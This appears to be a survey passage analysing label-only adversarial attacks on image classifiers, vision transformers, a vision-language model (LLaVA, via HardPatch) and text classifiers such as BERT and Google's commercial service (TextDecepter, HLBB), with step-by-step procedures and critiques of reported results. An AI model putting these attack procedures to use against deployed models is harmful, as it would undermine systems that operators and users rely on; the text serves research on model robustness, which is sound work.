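Both papers tested ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median Euclidean distance in untargeted attacks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The Sign-OPT paper labels its column "average" but calls the distance a median in the text, which is consistent with the success rates. A distance of 3 means that pixel values typically change by about two brightness levels out of 255.

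| Attack | Chen and colleagues: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Cheng, Singh and colleagues: 4,000 queries | 30,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | – | – | – |
| Sign-OPT | – | – | – | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

In each test the newer attack does much better than the older one. But the Boundary Attack's results differ greatly between the two halves of the table, reaching 2.71 after 20,000 queries in one and only 17.40 after 30,000 in the other. This is probably because the attacks started from different points. Chen and colleagues blended noise into the original photograph until the label changed, which gives a fairly close start, while the figure of 209.63 after 4,000 queries in the other half suggests a very distant one. The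 table therefore doesn't show that HopSkipJump is several times better than Sign-OPT.

Targeted attacks remained hard. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was 10.95 when the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, compared with 0.84 when any wrong label counted. Chen and colleagues suspected that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the attack in a poor local minimum.

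### Fewer dimensions, or no estimate at all

The cosine formula suggests that reducing d would improve the estimate. Several attacks from 2020 represent an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and add only coarse, low-frequency noise. One of them, GeoDA, keeps 5,625 of the 150,528 patterns. The same number of labels then gives a cosine about five times higher, measured against the part of the gradient that lies within those patterns. However, the closest adversarial example that can be reached with only these patterns is further from the original image.

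SurFree also uses low-frequency noise but does not estimate a gradient. Maho and colleagues, who developed it, noticed that the distance between HopSkipJump's adversarial example and the original input stays level for long stretches while the attack uses queries to estimate the gradient. SurFree uses those queries to try more directions.

SurFree picks a random direction and considers the plane that contains this direction, the original o and the current boundary point z. Within the plane, it moves along the circle whose diameter is the line from o to z. If the boundary is flat, the boundary point nearest to o in that plane lies on this circle. In the two-pixel example, the circle with diameter from (0, 0) to (3.33, 0) passes through the nearest boundary point, (1.2, 1.6). The attacker doesn't know how far round the circle to go, so SurFree tries a few angles on alternate sides, largest first,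 and refines the first success with a binary search. If every angle fails, it draws another direction.

Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with three attacks that estimate gradients, using a smaller network, ResNet-18, and identical starting points. After 500 queries, SurFree had brought 44% of images within a distance of 10. QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that uses low-frequency noise, reached 32%, GeoDA 25% and HopSkipJump 13%. After 10,000 queries, QEBA was ahead, with a mean distance of 2.09 against 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. Gradient estimates therefore seem worthwhile when an attack can make several thousand queries. HopSkipJump was at a disadvantage because it searched all the pixel values, and SurFree also did much worse when it searched all of them.

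### Approximate boundaries

Much recent work limits how much any pixel value can change and counts the queries an attacker needs to find an adversarial example within that limit. This limit suits a simpler search, such as RayS, a 2020 attack by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu. RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount and chooses only whether each goes up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It flips the signs in a large block, keeps the flip if the distance to the boundary falls, and moves on to smaller and smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that this flipping approximates the sign of the loss gradient, which the fast gradient sign method computes directly.

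RayS measures boundary distances with binary searches of about ten queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can compare two directions without measuring either distance. The attacker tries both directions at the same strength. If only one changes the label, that one is better. If both do, the attacker lowers the strength, and if neither does, raises it. In the earlier example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) both change the label at strength 4, neither does at strength 2, and only (1, 0.1) does at strength 3. Sign-OPT's test is a special case in which the attacker already knows one of the distances.

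The best strength to try is the median of the likely boundary distances. If a fraction a of directions would succeed at a given strength, the chance that exactly one of two independent directions succeeds is 2a(1 − a), which is highest at a = ½. At the median, each attempt therefore separates the two directions half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts on average, or four queries. In practice, comparisons took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

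Wang and colleagues tested attacks on six ImageNet models, allowing 10,000 queries and a change of at most 0.05 to each pixel value, about 13 brightness levels. The median version of ADBA succeeded on at least 99.3% of images for every model. On ResNet-50 it needed 686 queries on average, compared with 1,244 for RayS. It needed 652 on a Vision Transformer, so the change of architecture made little difference, at least for this attack.

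In the same test, HopSkipJump had a success rate of only 12.7% on ResNet-50. This is hard to believe as a general result, because Chen and colleagues reported that the attack came within 0.017 of the original for half of their ImageNet images after 5,000 queries. Wang and colleagues may have run the version of HopSkipJump that minimises Euclidean distance, or their newer copy of ResNet-50 may be harder to fool. The comparison with RayS is more trustworthy, because both attacks are designed for the same limit.

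These query counts are also low because the goal allows larger changes to the image. Changing every pixel value by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of 19.4, far larger than the distances that HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT eventually reach.

### Image attacks in 2025 and 2026

The newest attacks mostly try to start the search with better information. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, chooses its first direction without querying the model. It measures how strongly each wave pattern varies across small blocks of the original photograph, draws random noise with the same profile, and keeps only the sign of the resulting change at each pixel value. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the decision boundary in this direction was a change of 0.078 to each pixel value. The average was 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction, which increases every pixel value equally. The change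 allowed is typically limited to 0.05, so many images need little further search after DPAttack's first direction.

DPAttack then flips signs much as RayS does, but it flips neighbouring pixel values with the same starting sign as a group. Fixed blocks would cut across these groups and mix useful flips with harmful ones. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack succeeds more often than earlier attacks on both ordinary and specially hardened models, with the biggest advantage at low query budgets.

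The good start is more convincing than their explanation for it, which is that models are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural photographs. In the brightness channel, which matters most, the correlation between sensitivity and variation is 0.81 for a Vision Transformer but only 0.03 for ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is the model on which they measured the shorter distances.

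For targeted attacks, *GuidedRay* (2026) starts from one or more reference images that the model already assigns to the target class. These images needn't resemble the original. Using several gives the attacker more than one way to reach the target class, which addresses the weakness Chen and colleagues saw in starting from a single arbitrary image.

Surrogate models are the other source of advance information. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary, and its variant PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients to the estimate. By the cosine formula, if a surrogate's gradient had a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, an attacker searching all the pixel values of an ImageNet image would need about 2,400 labels to do equally well. The advantage shrinks if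 the surrogate's and target's architectures differ, and Chen and colleagues point out that a defender can weaken surrogate attacks by training the target on adversarial examples made with several other models.

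## Attacking image transformers by removing noise patch by patch

Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, expected older label-only attacks to waste queries on Vision Transformers because those attacks treat every part of the image alike. Their attack, Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), starts from a noisy image that the model misclassifies and removes the noise one square patch at a time. They designed it for transformers, but it helps about as much on convolutional networks.

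### Why transformers looked harder

One reason is that an attack on a transformer can start with more noise to remove within the same query budget. On ImageNet photographs, adding Gaussian noise until the label changed took a median distance of 96 for vit_s16, a small Vision Transformer with 16 × 16 patches, and 59 for the convolutional ResNet-101. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 63 and 39 brightness levels per pixel value. Model size also matters. Two of the smallest transformer-based models in the study started at 42 and 49, closer than ResNet-101.

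The other reason is that noise matters much more in some parts of an image than in others. Shi and colleagues argue that cutting an image into separate patches limits how much the noise in any one patch can affect the label. They measure a patch's sensitivity by multiplying its noise by a number κ between 0 and 1 while leaving the rest of the misclassified image unchanged. The sensitivity is the smallest κ for which the label stays wrong, which is the share of the patch's noise that the attacker has to keep. A sensitivity of 0 means the attacker can erase all the noise in the patch, and 1 means any reduction brings back the original label.

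This explains how the Boundary Attack gets stuck. If one patch has a sensitivity of 0.95, a step that shrinks all the noise by 10% will probably fail, even if the attack could remove all the noise from most other patches. Shi and colleagues prove that when a step fails, the more sensitive patches are more likely to be the cause. Their proof makes the simplifying assumption that each patch has a fixed threshold. Sensitivity actually depends on the noise elsewhere, so an attacker may be able to remove the noise from either of two patches but not both.

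The evidence that sensitivity to noise varies more between patches in transformers than in convolutional networks is thin. It comes from sensitivity maps for a few images, comparing ResNet-101 with r26_s32, a hybrid that passes the image through convolutional layers before the transformer. Only a few patches affected the label on ResNet-101, while sensitivity varied widely on the hybrid. But if only a few patches matter on ResNet-101, an attacker should be able to remove the noise from most of the image on that model too.

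### How PAR removes noise

Measuring the sensitivity of all 196 patches by binary search would take about 2,000 queries. PAR uses a cruder test that takes one query per square. It removes all the noise in the square and checks whether the label stays wrong.

1. Divide the image into large squares. For a 224 × 224 image, Shi and colleagues start with 16 squares of 56 × 56 pixels.
2. Keep two masks, which are tables with one entry per square. The first records how much noise the square contains. The second starts at 1 everywhere and changes to 0 where an attempt to clear the square has failed.
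3. Multiply the two masks and pick the square with the highest product, which is the noisiest one that hasn't yet resisted.
4. Remove all its noise and query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the change. If the original label comes back, restore the noise and set the second mask to 0 for that square.
5. When every product is zero, halve the side of the squares, reset both masks and repeat. Stop after the 7 × 7 squares, or earlier if the queries run out.

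The rule in step 4 is the one text attacks use when they put original words back.

With these settings PAR can use at most 1,360 queries, one for each square of each size. It needs far fewer, because clearing a large square removes the need to test the smaller ones inside it. Shi and colleagues report an average of 247 queries on vit_s16, compared with 449 when PAR starts with 14 × 14 squares.

On a version of vit_s16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes, PAR cut the median distance from 40.5 to 4.3. Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the noisy area, so roughly 1% of the original noise remains, enough to fill about a dozen 7 × 7 squares. PAR can only keep or erase the noise in those squares, not weaken it, so Shi and colleagues recommend it mainly as a first stage, followed by another attack that uses the remaining queries.

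### Results with a PAR start

The experiments covered 18 models, eight of them convolutional and ten transformers or hybrids. They used three datasets: ImageNet-21k, the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller images. Seven other attacks each ran alone and then from a starting point produced by PAR, with 1,000 queries in total either way.

On the ImageNet-21k version of vit_s16, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 16.4 when run alone and 3.6 when run after PAR. PAR accounted for most of that improvement, since it had already reached 4.3 before HopSkipJump started. SurFree improved only from 3.0 to 2.2 when run after PAR, and SurFree alone did better than PAR alone.

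HopSkipJump was at a disadvantage in this test because 1,000 queries allow only about five direction estimates. Shi and colleagues also rounded every image to whole brightness levels before querying the model, which is realistic but would erase most of HopSkipJump's tiny trial steps. Rounding probably hurt Sign-OPT too. On the standard ImageNet version of vit_s16, Sign-OPT got only from 96 to 83 with its whole query budget. The attacks that gained most from a PAR start were therefore ones that the test conditions had nearly disabled.

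PAR can also make an attack's median result slightly worse. On r_ti_16, a tiny hybrid, SurFree's median distance on ImageNet-21k rose from 0.95 to 1.01 after a PAR start, and on the larger vit_b16 it rose from 3.34 to 3.41. The average distance fell in both cases, from 2.25 to 1.91 on r_ti_16, so PAR seems to have helped with the hardest images and slightly worsened the results on typical ones. The results for the hybrid r50_s32 look wrong, because six different attacks have exactly the same median after PAR, 2.218, which is very unlikely for separate searches on thousands of images.

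### Does the gain come from transformers?

On Tiny-ImageNet, starting with PAR reduced HopSkipJump's distance on the convolutional ResNet-18 from 0.96 to 0.40, but SurFree's only from 0.143 to 0.140. Comparing these figures with those for vit_s16 on ImageNet-21k gives only weak evidence that PAR helps more on transformers, because the two tests also differ in picture size and number of classes. The results on standard ImageNet are a better guide, because Shi and colleagues ran both kinds of model on the same dataset. The table shows median distances.

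| Model | Starting noise | PAR alone | HopSkipJump | PAR, then HopSkipJump | SurFree | PAR, then SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 58.6 | 9.2 | 35.1 | 8.9 | 12.3 | 6.1 |
| DenseNet-161 (convolutional) | 54.4 | 10.1 | 30.2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 34.8 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| SENet-154 (convolutional) | 49.5 | 7.8 | 29.4 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
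| r26_s32 (hybrid) | 94.7 | 14.7 | 63.7 | 13.8 | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| vit_s16 (transformer) | 96.3 | 15.1 | 65.8 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 9.8 |

PAR alone removed 81% to 84% of the starting distance on all six models, including 84% on both ResNet-101 and vit_s16. Starting from PAR improved SurFree more on ResNet-101 (50%) than on vit_s16 (38%). Adversarial images for the transformer end up further from the originals because they start further away.

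So PAR seems to exploit something more general than the design of transformers. Gaussian noise covers the whole image evenly, but a classifier's decision usually depends on part of it, so much of the noise is unnecessary whatever the architecture. An attack that starts from better-placed noise would presumably gain less from PAR.

### AdvViT

Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, object that PAR concentrates its noise in a few visible squares and ignores the patches into which the transformer divides the image. They also start from the premise that transformers are highly sensitive to changes in a single patch, whereas Shi and colleagues hold that a transformer dilutes the noise in any one patch. Both could be right, because *Patch-Fool*, which Zhou and colleagues cite for their view, optimises its changes, while PAR's noise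 is random.

Their attack, AdvViT, runs Sign-OPT in a smaller space. It cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches and describes each one as a sum of wave patterns. It then changes only the 3 × 3 coarsest patterns in each colour channel of each patch, which leaves 5,292 numbers to search instead of 150,528. GeoDA keeps a similar number, 5,625, but its waves span the whole image, while AdvViT's stop at the edge of each patch. AdvViT also makes larger changes in patches where the pixel values vary a lot, since people are less likely to notice them there. A second version, AdvViT+, uses Sign-OPT+, an improved form of Sign-OPT.

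Zhou and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet photographs on two convolutional networks and six transformers. The transformers were three sizes of DeiT, a Vision Transformer trained to need less data, and three sizes of Swin, which computes attention within small windows. An attack succeeded if it got within a distance of 5. On the small DeiT model, AdvViT+ succeeded on 72% of images and Sign-OPT+ on 45%. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Sign-OPT+ did better, succeeding on 67% of images compared with 58% for AdvViT+. Unlike PAR, AdvViT seems to depend on the architecture.

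Most of its gain comes from the restriction to coarse patterns, which raised the success rate on the small DeiT model from 13% to 63%. Weighting the patches by their variation added another nine points.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the attack works best when its patches match the model's own. On the smallest DeiT model, the average distance was 3.2 with 16 × 16 patches and 3.7 with both 8 × 8 and 20 × 20 patches. This is weak support, because the comparison covered only one model and had no convolutional network as a control. They also kept the number of coarse patterns at 3/16 of the patch width, which is a whole number only for 16 × 16 patches, and a 224-pixel image doesn't divide evenly into 20-pixel patches. AdvViT+ improved on Sign-OPT+ on all three Swin models, which start from 4 × 4 patches, so an exact match isn't necessary.

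Two measurements by Liu and colleagues also make the match look less important. Their attack, DPAttack, builds its starting direction from blocks of wave patterns too, and block size made only a mild difference on a given model. They also found that in the strongest parts of each network's gradient, runs of the same sign averaged about one pixel value in convolutional networks and two in transformers. Transformer gradients are slightly smoother by this measure, but the runs are far shorter than a 16-pixel patch.

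PAR did badly as a complete attack in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, succeeding on 17% of images against the small DeiT model and 53% against ResNet-50. Because PAR stops once it has tried its smallest squares, these results are weak evidence about how useful it is as a first stage. They do confirm that PAR has no special advantage on transformers.

### Ranking patches in vision-language models

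PAR always tries the noisiest untested square first, but Shi and colleagues don't compare this order with a random one. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) later made such a comparison for HardPatch, an attack on models that answer questions about images, in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*. HardPatch cuts an image into 49 patches, blacks out each in turn, and measures how much the model's written answer changes. It then puts optimised noise into up to four of the most sensitive patches, whereas PAR looks for insensitive patches so that it can remove noise from them.

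Ranking the patches clearly helped the attack. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, the attack had to push the model's answers towards a chosen text. On a classification task, the similarity to that text was 0.88 with ranked patches, 0.73 with patches in random order, and 0.39 without any attack.

HardPatch isn't strictly a hard-label attack, because a written answer reveals more than a class label. The attacker can compare two answers and see which is closer to the goal, so the answer works as a rough score. Ai and colleagues also report a total of 100 to 300 queries, which is hard to reconcile with settings that allow 100 rounds of 200 trials, or 20,000 queries, for each patch. The reported total is possible only if nearly every attack succeeds in the first round.

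### Are transformers harder to fool?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks, noting that AdvViT+ succeeded less often on ResNet-50 than on four of the six transformers. But AdvViT+ suits transformers and does worse than its rivals on ResNet-50, so it is fairer to compare the success rate of the most successful attack on each model. That rate is 70% for ResNet-50 and 85% for VGG-16, while for the transformers it ranges from 50% for the largest Swin model to 84% for the smallest DeiT. The conclusion still holds, but only because two of the DeiT models were easier to fool than ResNet-50.

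In larger tests, the result depends on the query budget. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, ran plain Sign-OPT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the mean distance reached after a given number of queries. GC ViT is another transformer, which combines attention within small windows with attention across the whole image.

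| Model | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Vision Transformer | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| GC ViT | 57.9 | 35.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| Swin | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |

The Vision Transformer is harder to fool than ResNet-101 at first, as Shi and colleagues expected, but the difference disappears by 5,000 queries. The early difference seems to arise because the attack starts further from the original image, since the decision boundary near that image is no further away. Swin remains about twice as hard to fool as ResNet-101 throughout. Transformers are therefore harder to fool at small query budgets, but with thousands of queries they differ more from each other than the plain Vision Transformer does from ResNet-101.

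Shortcuts developed on convolutional networks carry over unevenly to transformers. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports that after 2,000 queries, QEBA, which uses low-frequency noise, reached a distance 63% shorter than HopSkipJump's on the convolutional Inception-v4, but only 32% shorter on Swin. The two models take images of different sizes, so only the percentages are comparable between them. Low-frequency waves that span the whole image seem to work less well on Swin, although the same paper's own attack improved substantially on both models when it searched a coarser, 56 × 56 version of the image.

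Visible changes show a more consistent difference. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes DevoPatch, which replaces one rectangle of the original with the same rectangle from a photograph of another class. The attack has to find only four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners. It keeps a small population of rectangles, combines and shifts them at random, and favours the smallest ones that still fool the model. It succeeded on every image with about 1,300 queries, and the rectangle covered an average of 10.0% of the picture on ResNet-152 and 13.8% on a Vision Transformer. The larger rectangle fits the argument that damage to one region affects a transformer less. But MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into patches and has no self-attention, needed 14.8%, so the cause may be the patches and not the attention.

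Training may matter more than either. CLIP learns to match images with written descriptions and can classify a photograph by choosing the best-matching class name. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* includes an attack on a version of CLIP that processes images with a large Vision Transformer. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT was still at an average distance of 35.7, almost eight times its distance on the Vision Transformer tested by Ma and colleagues. Both networks are Vision Transformers, but the CLIP model is larger as well as differently trained, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

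## Genetic search over synonyms in text classifiers

An attacker can't add a little noise to a text as they can to an image, so two attacks from 2020 swap words for synonyms. TextDecepter, from August, uses the classifier's labels for excerpts of the text to choose which words to change. HLBB, from December, changes words at random and then looks for the misclassified text closest in meaning to the original.

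### TextDecepter and the labels of excerpts

An attacker who sees scores can find the important words by deleting each one and checking how far the score falls. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use this method in their attack TextFooler. If the attacker sees only labels, deleting one word usually doesn't change the label. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, therefore queries the classifier with parts of the text.

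Suppose a model labels a six-sentence review positive but, given each sentence separately, labels four positive and two negative. The attacker joins the two negative sentences, which should make a negative text, and adds the positive ones back one at a time. Any sentence that turns this text positive on its own ranks as most important. The attacker then tries the remaining positive sentences in pairs, then in threes. The method assumes that the sentences' contributions add up, and the number of combinations can double with each extra sentence.

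The attack ranks words by part of speech, with adjectives first, then adverbs, then nouns, so the ranking takes no queries. It then tries synonyms, preferring one that changes the whole review's label. If none does, it accepts one that changes the label of the sentence containing the word, or else the label of one of the mixed excerpts. These excerpts should lie closer to the decision boundary than the full review, so a change in their labels can show progress even when the review's label stays the same. Once the review's label changes, the attack restores every original word it can.

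Saxena also tried the attack without the excerpts, accepting a synonym only if it flipped the whole review's label by itself. This cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 88.3% to 63.2% on IMDB film reviews, so a single synonym flipped the label of more than a quarter of the reviews BERT had classified correctly. With the excerpts, accuracy fell to 30.9%, with 2.1% of words changed. The attack also reduced the accuracy of Google's commercial language service on short film reviews from 76.4% to about 17%. Google's model labelled "strange and beautiful film" positive and "strange and resplendent film" negative.

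### How HLBB searches

HLBB uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and changes the results further. It doesn't try to find the important words first.

1. **Random start.** Pick 30% of the positions in the text at random. Replace the words there one by one, each with a random word from its synonym set, until the label flips.
2. **Restoration.** Put each original word back on its own and discard the restorations that bring back the correct label. Rank the rest by how similar they make the text to the original. Restore the words in that order, stopping at the first one that brings back the correct label.
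3. **Mutation.** Take one word that is still replaced and try the original in its place. If that brings back the correct label, try every synonym in the set instead, and keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. Doing this once for each replaced word gives the first population.
4. **Selection.** Draw two parents from the population, favouring texts that are more similar to the original.
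5. **Crossover.** Make new texts by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random. Discard those that the model labels correctly, mutate the rest, and return to step 4.

Maheshwary and colleagues used a population of 30 and up to 100 generations, and always carried the best text forward.

The fitness function ranks candidates by their similarity to the original text. The attacker computes this similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns each text into a vector, so the score requires no queries to the target and contains no information about it. The attacker uses the target's label only to pass or fail each candidate.

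HLBB reverses the direction of an earlier attack that used scores. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used the same genetic operations on synonyms, but measured fitness by the probability the target gave to the wrong class. Their search starts with correctly classified texts and increases that probability until one is misclassified. If the attacker saw only labels, all those starting texts would have the same fitness, so the search would have nothing to guide it. HLBB therefore crosses the decision boundary by chance first, then searches back towards the original text.

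The reversal can also help limit the number of changed words. A search that stops at the first flip does little to reduce that number, and Alzantot and colleagues changed 14.7% of the words in IMDB reviews on average. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, still use the target's scores as fitness. Their attack lowered accuracy more than the two attacks it was compared with, but changed almost twice as many words.

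### A four-word example

In this example, the review is "funny and touching film", and each content word has two synonyms: "comical" or "laughable" for "funny", "moving" or "emotive" for "touching", and "movie" or "footage" for "film". The labels are invented, and the example ignores the 30% limit, which would allow only one change in a text this short.

The random start produces "laughable and emotive footage", which the model labels negative. Restoring "film" brings the text closest to the original without changing the label, so the attack keeps that change. Restoring "touching" as well would make the label positive again, so the attack stops at "laughable and emotive film".

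Mutation now changes the two replaced words one at a time. Restoring "funny" would make the model label the review positive, but "comical and emotive film" is still labeled negative and is closer to the original. For the second word, "touching" makes the label positive, but "laughable and moving film" is still labeled negative. Crossover can then combine "comical" and "moving" from the two negative texts to make "comical and moving film". If the model labels that negative too, it becomes the best candidate so far.

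HLBB mutates only the positions that are still changed after restoration, so it can never return to "film" in the example or change any word that the random start missed. If changing one of those words alone would have fooled the model, HLBB won't find that substitution.

Selection is also very weak. A text's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e raised to its similarity, so a text with similarity 0.9 is only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one with 0.8. Most of the improvement must therefore come from mutation, which picks the best of up to 50 synonyms, and from keeping the best text. *LBA* criticises HLBB for getting stuck in local optima, and these two features probably contribute to the problem.

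### Results in 2020

Maheshwary and colleagues tested HLBB on 1,000 examples from each of seven datasets. Five are for classifying text by sentiment or topic. The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, are for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares HLBB's results on BERT with those of TextFooler, which uses the model's scores.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | Words changed | After HLBB | Words changed |
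|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 90.0% | 13.6% | 6.10% | 1.1% | 3.13% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 96.5% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 5.2% | 6.37% |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 79.1% | 18.2% | 17.7% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| SNLI | 89.1% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 16.7% |
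| MultiNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% | 5.2% | 13.5% |

IMDB reviews average 215 words, so HLBB changed about seven words per review and TextFooler about thirteen. HLBB did better despite having less information. It does most of its work after the label flips, whereas TextFooler stops at that point and never restores a word. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes HLBB as query-intensive.

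TextFooler also worked under tighter limits. Jin and colleagues accepted a synonym only if the cosine similarity between its word vector and the original word's was at least 0.7, and they set a minimum similarity for the whole text. Maheshwary and colleagues mention neither limit. They discarded results with more than 25% of words changed, but don't say whether they counted these as failures. The comparison is evidence that a long search can make up for missing scores, but not that scores are of little use.

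HLBB had a smaller advantage over a stronger score-based attack that uses particle swarm optimisation, another population method. On IMDB reviews, HLBB succeeded against BERT 98.9% of the time and changed 3.13% of words, compared with 98.7% and 3.69% for the particle swarm attack. On SNLI, HLBB succeeded more often (94.8% vs 78.9%) but changed more words (16.7% vs 11.7%).

Replacing a word with a listed synonym can change a text's meaning. In one of the published SNLI-style examples, the premise is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the hypothesis is that a 90-minute journey could take us to larger ski resorts. HLBB replaced "ski" with "skating" in the hypothesis, and BERT's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral". But the premise doesn't mention skating resorts, so "neutral" is the right answer and the attack has failed by the usual definition. Such cases may be uncommon,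 since human raters gave 92% of a sample of altered SNLI examples their original label.

### What restoration and genetic search contribute

Maheshwary and colleagues also ran HLBB against BERT with parts of it removed. The table shows the average share of words changed.

| Steps used after the random start | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| Restoration only | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
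| Genetic search only | 4.2% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

On IMDB, the random start changes about 43 words, restoration alone reduces that to 13, and adding the genetic search reduces it to 7. The simple restoration step thus achieves over 80% of the total reduction. It also makes the genetic search at least five times faster by leaving it fewer words to work on.

The two steps overlap, because every mutation begins by trying to restore the original word. "Genetic search only" therefore includes much restoration. The table also can't show how much selection and crossover add, which would require a control that applies mutation repeatedly to a single text, with no population. Alzantot and colleagues ran a similar control on their own attack, and its success rate on IMDB fell from 97% to 52%. The population clearly helped their attack, but the target's probabilities guided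 it. Without that guidance, HLBB's population might matter less.

Another experiment tested the synonym-based start by allowing any vocabulary word as a replacement. The final share of words changed rose from 3.1% to 3.7% on IMDB, but from 6.7% to 15.3% on Yelp and from 10.7% to 18.0% on MR. An image attack can start from pure noise because it can later shrink the noise everywhere at once. HLBB can remove a bad replacement only if the original word or one of its synonyms also keeps the label wrong, so a poor start is harder to repair.

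### Was HLBB the first?

Maheshwary and colleagues write that, as far as they knew, they were the first to explore the label-only setting for language. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) still credits them with the first such attack on text. But TextDecepter came out four months earlier, and Saxena made the same claim for it. The HLBB paper doesn't cite TextDecepter, and the two projects may well have been independent.

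Both claims leave out or understate a 2017 attack that Maheshwary and colleagues themselves list as earlier decision-based work. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn vectors into sentences, and another network to do the reverse. Their attack, which needs no scores, samples vectors in a widening range around the original sentence's vector until one of the resulting sentences changes the model's prediction. Replacing "The man is walking his dog" with "The man is walking by the dog" changed one model's prediction from contradiction to entailment. The same search worked on images of handwritten digits and churches.

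The GAN attack needs a large collection of unlabelled text similar to the target's, and it rewrites whole sentences, so the meaning can drift. Against the most accurate of the three models, the sentence about the man walking his dog became one about a man winning a race. These drawbacks are reasons to prefer HLBB, but they don't justify calling it first.

HLBB's reported advantage over the GAN attack is also doubtful. Maheshwary and colleagues report success rates on SNLI of 96.6% for HLBB and 69.6% for the GAN attack. The 69.6% figure may be a copying error, because it is exactly the test accuracy that Zhao and colleagues list for one of their target models.

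A narrower claim holds up better. Of these attacks, HLBB was the first to search a population of synonym replacements using only labels.

### Older roots, in spam and in images

Restoration is older than any of these attacks. Lowd and Meek used it in their 2005 attack on spam filters. An image version appeared in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), whose Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the model misclassifies the image, then resets pixels one by one while the label stays wrong. TextDecepter used restoration next, followed by HLBB, and neither paper cites the two earlier versions. Restoration is an obvious idea whenever an attacker can count changes and undo them separately, so its appearance in both image and text attacks isn't good evidence of borrowing.

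HLBB's overall plan resembles that of image attacks. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a misclassified input and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. Maheshwary and colleagues cite the Boundary Attack and OPT as the image attacks that opened up the label-only setting.

An even closer match is an attack they don't cite. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, minimise

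D(x′, x) + δ

where D is again the distance from the original image, and δ is zero if x′ fools the model and infinite if it doesn't. HLBB's objective is the same with the sign reversed and similarity in place of distance, and even the notation is nearly the same. Using the label only as a pass or fail test was therefore already part of an evolutionary attack on images.

Dong and colleagues draw random noise on a coarse grid, enlarge it to the size of the image and add it to the current candidate. They prove that if the noise had no preferred direction, the number of draws needed for one improvement would grow with the square of the number of pixel values, so they also push every step towards the original image. Text has no equivalent of coarse noise, so HLBB generates candidates using the synonym sets from TextFooler and the genetic operations of Alzantot and colleagues. It also pushes candidates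 towards the original text, by trying the original word before any synonym in each mutation.

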